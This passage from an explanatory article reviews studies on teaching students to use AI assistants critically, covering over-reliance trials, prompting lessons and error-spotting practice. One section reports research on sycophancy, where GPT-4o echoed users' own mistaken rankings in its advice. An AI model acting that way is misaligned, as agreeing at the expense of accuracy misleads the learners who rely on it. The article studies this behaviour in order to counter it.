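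Students may also learn more if they attempt a problem before getting help. *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, by Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, describes Kapur's research on *productive failure*, in which students try a new kind of problem, usually without success, before a teacher explains the standard method. These students learned more than those who got the explanation first. The approach depends on students getting a correct explanation after their attempt, which a fallible assistant can't guarantee.

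### Lessons about AI

*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson in which first-year physics students at Virginia Tech learned about overconfidence by experiencing it. They used an AI assistant of their choice to learn how to solve a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch when its source or the listener moves. The listener in the problem was moving towards the source. Nearly all the students got the right answer, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10.

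They then had to solve a second problem from their notes, without an assistant. This time the source moved, which requires a different formula. If *f* is the original frequency, *v* the speed of sound and *u* the speed of whatever is moving, the listener hears

$$f\left(1+\frac{u}{v}\right)\ \text{when the listener approaches},\qquad \frac{f}{1-u/v}\ \text{when the source approaches}$$

At half the speed of sound, a 600 Hz tone becomes 900 Hz in the first case and 1,200 Hz in the second. Most students got the second problem wrong, and many of them seemed confident in their answers.

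The students had overestimated how far a correct method applied. They weren't repeating a hallucination, because the assistants had mostly given correct help with the first problem. A class that learned the first problem from a textbook might have made the same mistake, but O'Brien and colleagues had no such class for comparison.

The lesson took two 75-minute classes and also covered how language models work and research on how they affect learning. Afterwards, 88% of students agreed that help from a language model could give them a false sense of confidence, compared with 58% before. The share who said they used models to get solutions more often than was ideal for learning rose from 53% to 75%. The students became warier of how using models affected their learning, but their opinions of the models' accuracy on introductory physics barely changed.

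These are changes in attitude, and the researchers did not observe how students used assistants after the lesson. Fifty-three students took the first survey and 42 took the second. Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not compare each student's answers across the two. The share of students who said that deadline pressure would be a likely reason for using a model rose from 65% to 88%, which suggests that behaviour may change more slowly than attitudes.

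In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) taught 22 students who had recently taken a first programming course to write prompts that ask an assistant to teach them. In this scheme, a good prompt gives the assistant a role, describes the problem, the learner's level and the difficulty, tells it not to give a direct solution, and chooses a teaching method, such as a worked example. Students practised by writing prompts for fictional classmates who were stuck.

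Students' prompts improved on all six parts, with the average score for specifying a teaching method, for example, rising from 0.44 to 0.83 out of 1. Their confidence in using AI for learning rose from 3.72 to 4.63 out of 5. Before the lesson, confidence had no clear relationship with test performance (correlation −0.15), but afterwards more confident students tended to write better prompts (0.54).

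The final test covered exactly what the lesson had taught, and there was no comparison group. Xiao and colleagues also did not measure whether students kept writing such prompts or caught more errors. Sixteen students said they were extremely willing to use the method in future, but some complained that the prompts were too long. An assistant prompted to teach in smaller steps can still make a mistake in any of them.

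In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a lesson can change behaviour. They gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, with practice in judging replies and revising prompts. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with an assistant, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information and were likely to produce a poor reply, but the pupils didn't know this. The analysis included 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

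| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

When pupils were likely to need more information, those in the workshop asked for it about twice as often as the others. They were also better at judging whether the assistant's replies were correct. Treating a complete prompt as a right answer and an incomplete one as a wrong answer gives an AUC of 0.61 for the workshop pupils and 0.56 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The workshop therefore had a clearer effect on what pupils did after a poor reply than on their ability to spot a poor prompt.

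The workshop only slightly changed pupils' ratings of AI, and neither those ratings nor a questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking predicted their behaviour or scores. A teacher relying only on questionnaires would have concluded that the workshop did almost nothing.

Class timetables decided who attended, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability, which the researchers did not measure beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker students, their absence made the workshop look more effective. The test also used incomplete prompts instead of planted errors. A pupil who asks a follow-up question after a vague reply may still accept a precise but false one.

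Pupils without the workshop also scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils had no such loss. Encouraging students to reject what an assistant offers can therefore do harm unless they also learn what to replace it with.

### Lessons and wrong answers

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether a lesson makes students accept fewer errors. They randomly assigned final-year high-school students to a control group or a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce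 this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, students who read the text ignored more of the correct recommendations.

So the text made students less willing to use good advice without protecting them from bad advice, which is an even worse result than Learner B's. In experiments by Peters and Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI system whose quality fell over time. Urging them to be sceptical also did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research programme where both work.

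A lesson about which questions to ask may be easier to apply. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues gave Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. Both formats made people less inclined to ask it higher-risk questions but didn't change their interest in asking lower-risk ones. A good lesson should produce this selective caution, but the trial measured people's intentions, not what they later asked.

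Assistants can also repeat a learner's own mistakes. This is called *sycophancy* when it comes from agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether training could prevent this. They recruited 60 adults, with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots, to rank items by how useful they would be for surviving an emergency. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. They did this for two scenarios before the training and two after.

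All participants watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One randomly chosen group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

GPT-4o gave worse advice to people who started with worse rankings. On average, participants' initial choices included 2.2 items that were not among the experts' top choices. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the assistant's recommendations. Participants' final rankings were also less accurate when the assistant repeated more of their errors. These results don't prove that the assistant copied the errors, because people and language models can make the same mistakes about survival.

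Compared with the general tips, the special training cut by about three-quarters the odds that the assistant would put a person's wrong item in the same position. For example, if someone wrongly ranked a mirror second after the training, the assistant was less likely to rank it second too, but no less likely to recommend it. The training had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final rankings.

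Even the reduction in copying is somewhat uncertain. On a related measure, the trained group's ranking of wrong items was closer to the assistant's than the other group's was before the training, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Both groups also watched the introductory video, so the experiment can't show how general teaching about AI compares with none.

The result suggests a way to reconcile two conflicting pieces of advice. Attempting a problem first is useful, but showing the attempt to an assistant may lead it to repeat any error. A student could write down an answer, ask the question without mentioning that answer, and then compare the two. Koyuturk and colleagues taught people to leave their assumptions out of prompts, but did not test this procedure separately.

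Lessons about AI can therefore change attitudes and behaviour, but neither change reliably protects students from wrong answers. The workshop with the clearest effect on behaviour gave pupils practice in responding to poor replies, while the text about ChatGPT mostly gave readers reasons to doubt it. The trials differed in too many other ways to show that practice caused the clearer effect.

### Basics first, then outside checks

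Tiffany Li advises keeping chatbots away from students until they know the basics, but nobody has compared early and late access to the same fallible tutor. Delaying access would also withhold correct explanations from beginners, who may need them most. A fair trial would have to measure that loss as well as the errors avoided.

Mahmoud makes a similar proposal for software engineering. Students would first do some work without AI to build the understanding they need to criticise its output. They would then practise on examples of five kinds: correct output, obvious errors, subtle errors, plausible output that doesn't suit the situation, and output that is correct for the wrong reason. Mahmoud regards well-calibrated reliance as a skill to teach and assess like any other. The framework is based on a review of research, and no trial has tested it as a whole.

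Practice in spotting errors needs to include correct examples. A student who sees only errors can get full marks by rejecting everything, which would be a bad habit with an assistant that is usually right. Even an equal mix of correct and incorrect examples may teach too much suspicion.

Students need tests from outside the conversation because an assistant's output can be correct for the wrong reason. Suppose an assistant writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It gives the right answer for 2000 and 2024, but 2000 was a leap year because it is divisible by 400. The program gives the wrong answer for 1900, which was not a leap year because it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the assistant also wrote the tests, it might choose only years for which its rule works. A student who looked up the calendar rule would know to test 1900.

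Mahmoud lists other outside checks, such as specifications, documentation and measurements, and argues that students need stronger checks as they hand over more work to the assistant. A teacher could test whether students understood a program, even a perfect one, by asking them to change it later without the assistant.

In other subjects, an outside check might be a textbook definition, a unit calculation or a second worked example from a teacher. Students also have to use the check, and many skip a tutor's guidance when they only want an answer, so teachers may need to give marks for checking.

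### Learners with low self-confidence

Practice on errors could discourage students who already doubt themselves. The best evidence on this is indirect. In 2019, Richey and colleagues reanalyzed data from pupils learning decimals, some of whom had corrected erroneous examples while others had solved ordinary problems. The researchers trained a program to detect "confrustion", their term for a mixture of confusion and frustration, from pupils' actions in the tutoring system.

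Pupils who worked on erroneous examples showed more confrustion (confusion and frustration) but did better on a delayed test. In both groups, though, pupils who showed more confrustion tended to do worse. Richey and colleagues conclude that erroneous examples helped pupils despite the confrustion, not because of it. They cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which found that short periods of confusion went with better results and long ones with worse results. That is a reason to explain the error before a student has struggled with it for long, though it may be that weaker students both stay confused for longer and do worse.

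In a 2007 experiment by Große and Renkl, a mix of correct and incorrect examples helped students who already knew the subject well, but students who knew less did better with correct examples alone. In a 2012 experiment by Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, students had more support as they compared correct and incorrect examples, and prior knowledge did not affect how much they benefited. Beginners should probably see mistakes clearly marked and next to correct solutions before they have to find mistakes on their own.

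None of this research shows how error practice affects students with low self-confidence, because neither feeling confused during an exercise nor knowing little is the same as doubting one's ability. The newer trials don't show this either. Eleftheriou and colleagues did not analyse whether the modes worked differently for different kinds of learner, and Xiao and colleagues' students became more confident about using AI after the lesson, not about programming.

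Of the methods tested, guided hints look like a sensible first choice for these students. They produced the largest gain in Deep3 without a detectable increase in workload, and they let a student solve part of the problem instead of reading a finished answer. Explaining answers back may suit overconfident students better. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that people could stop using a tool that makes them feel less capable, and their study was too short to test this.

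When students practice finding errors, a teacher could present the mistake as someone else's, tell them whether the solution contains one, and start with errors they know enough to catch. A student like Maya, who underrates her answers, also needs practice on problems where she is right and the assistant is wrong, and she needs to be told so afterward. Otherwise, she may learn that assistants make mistakes but not that she can catch them.
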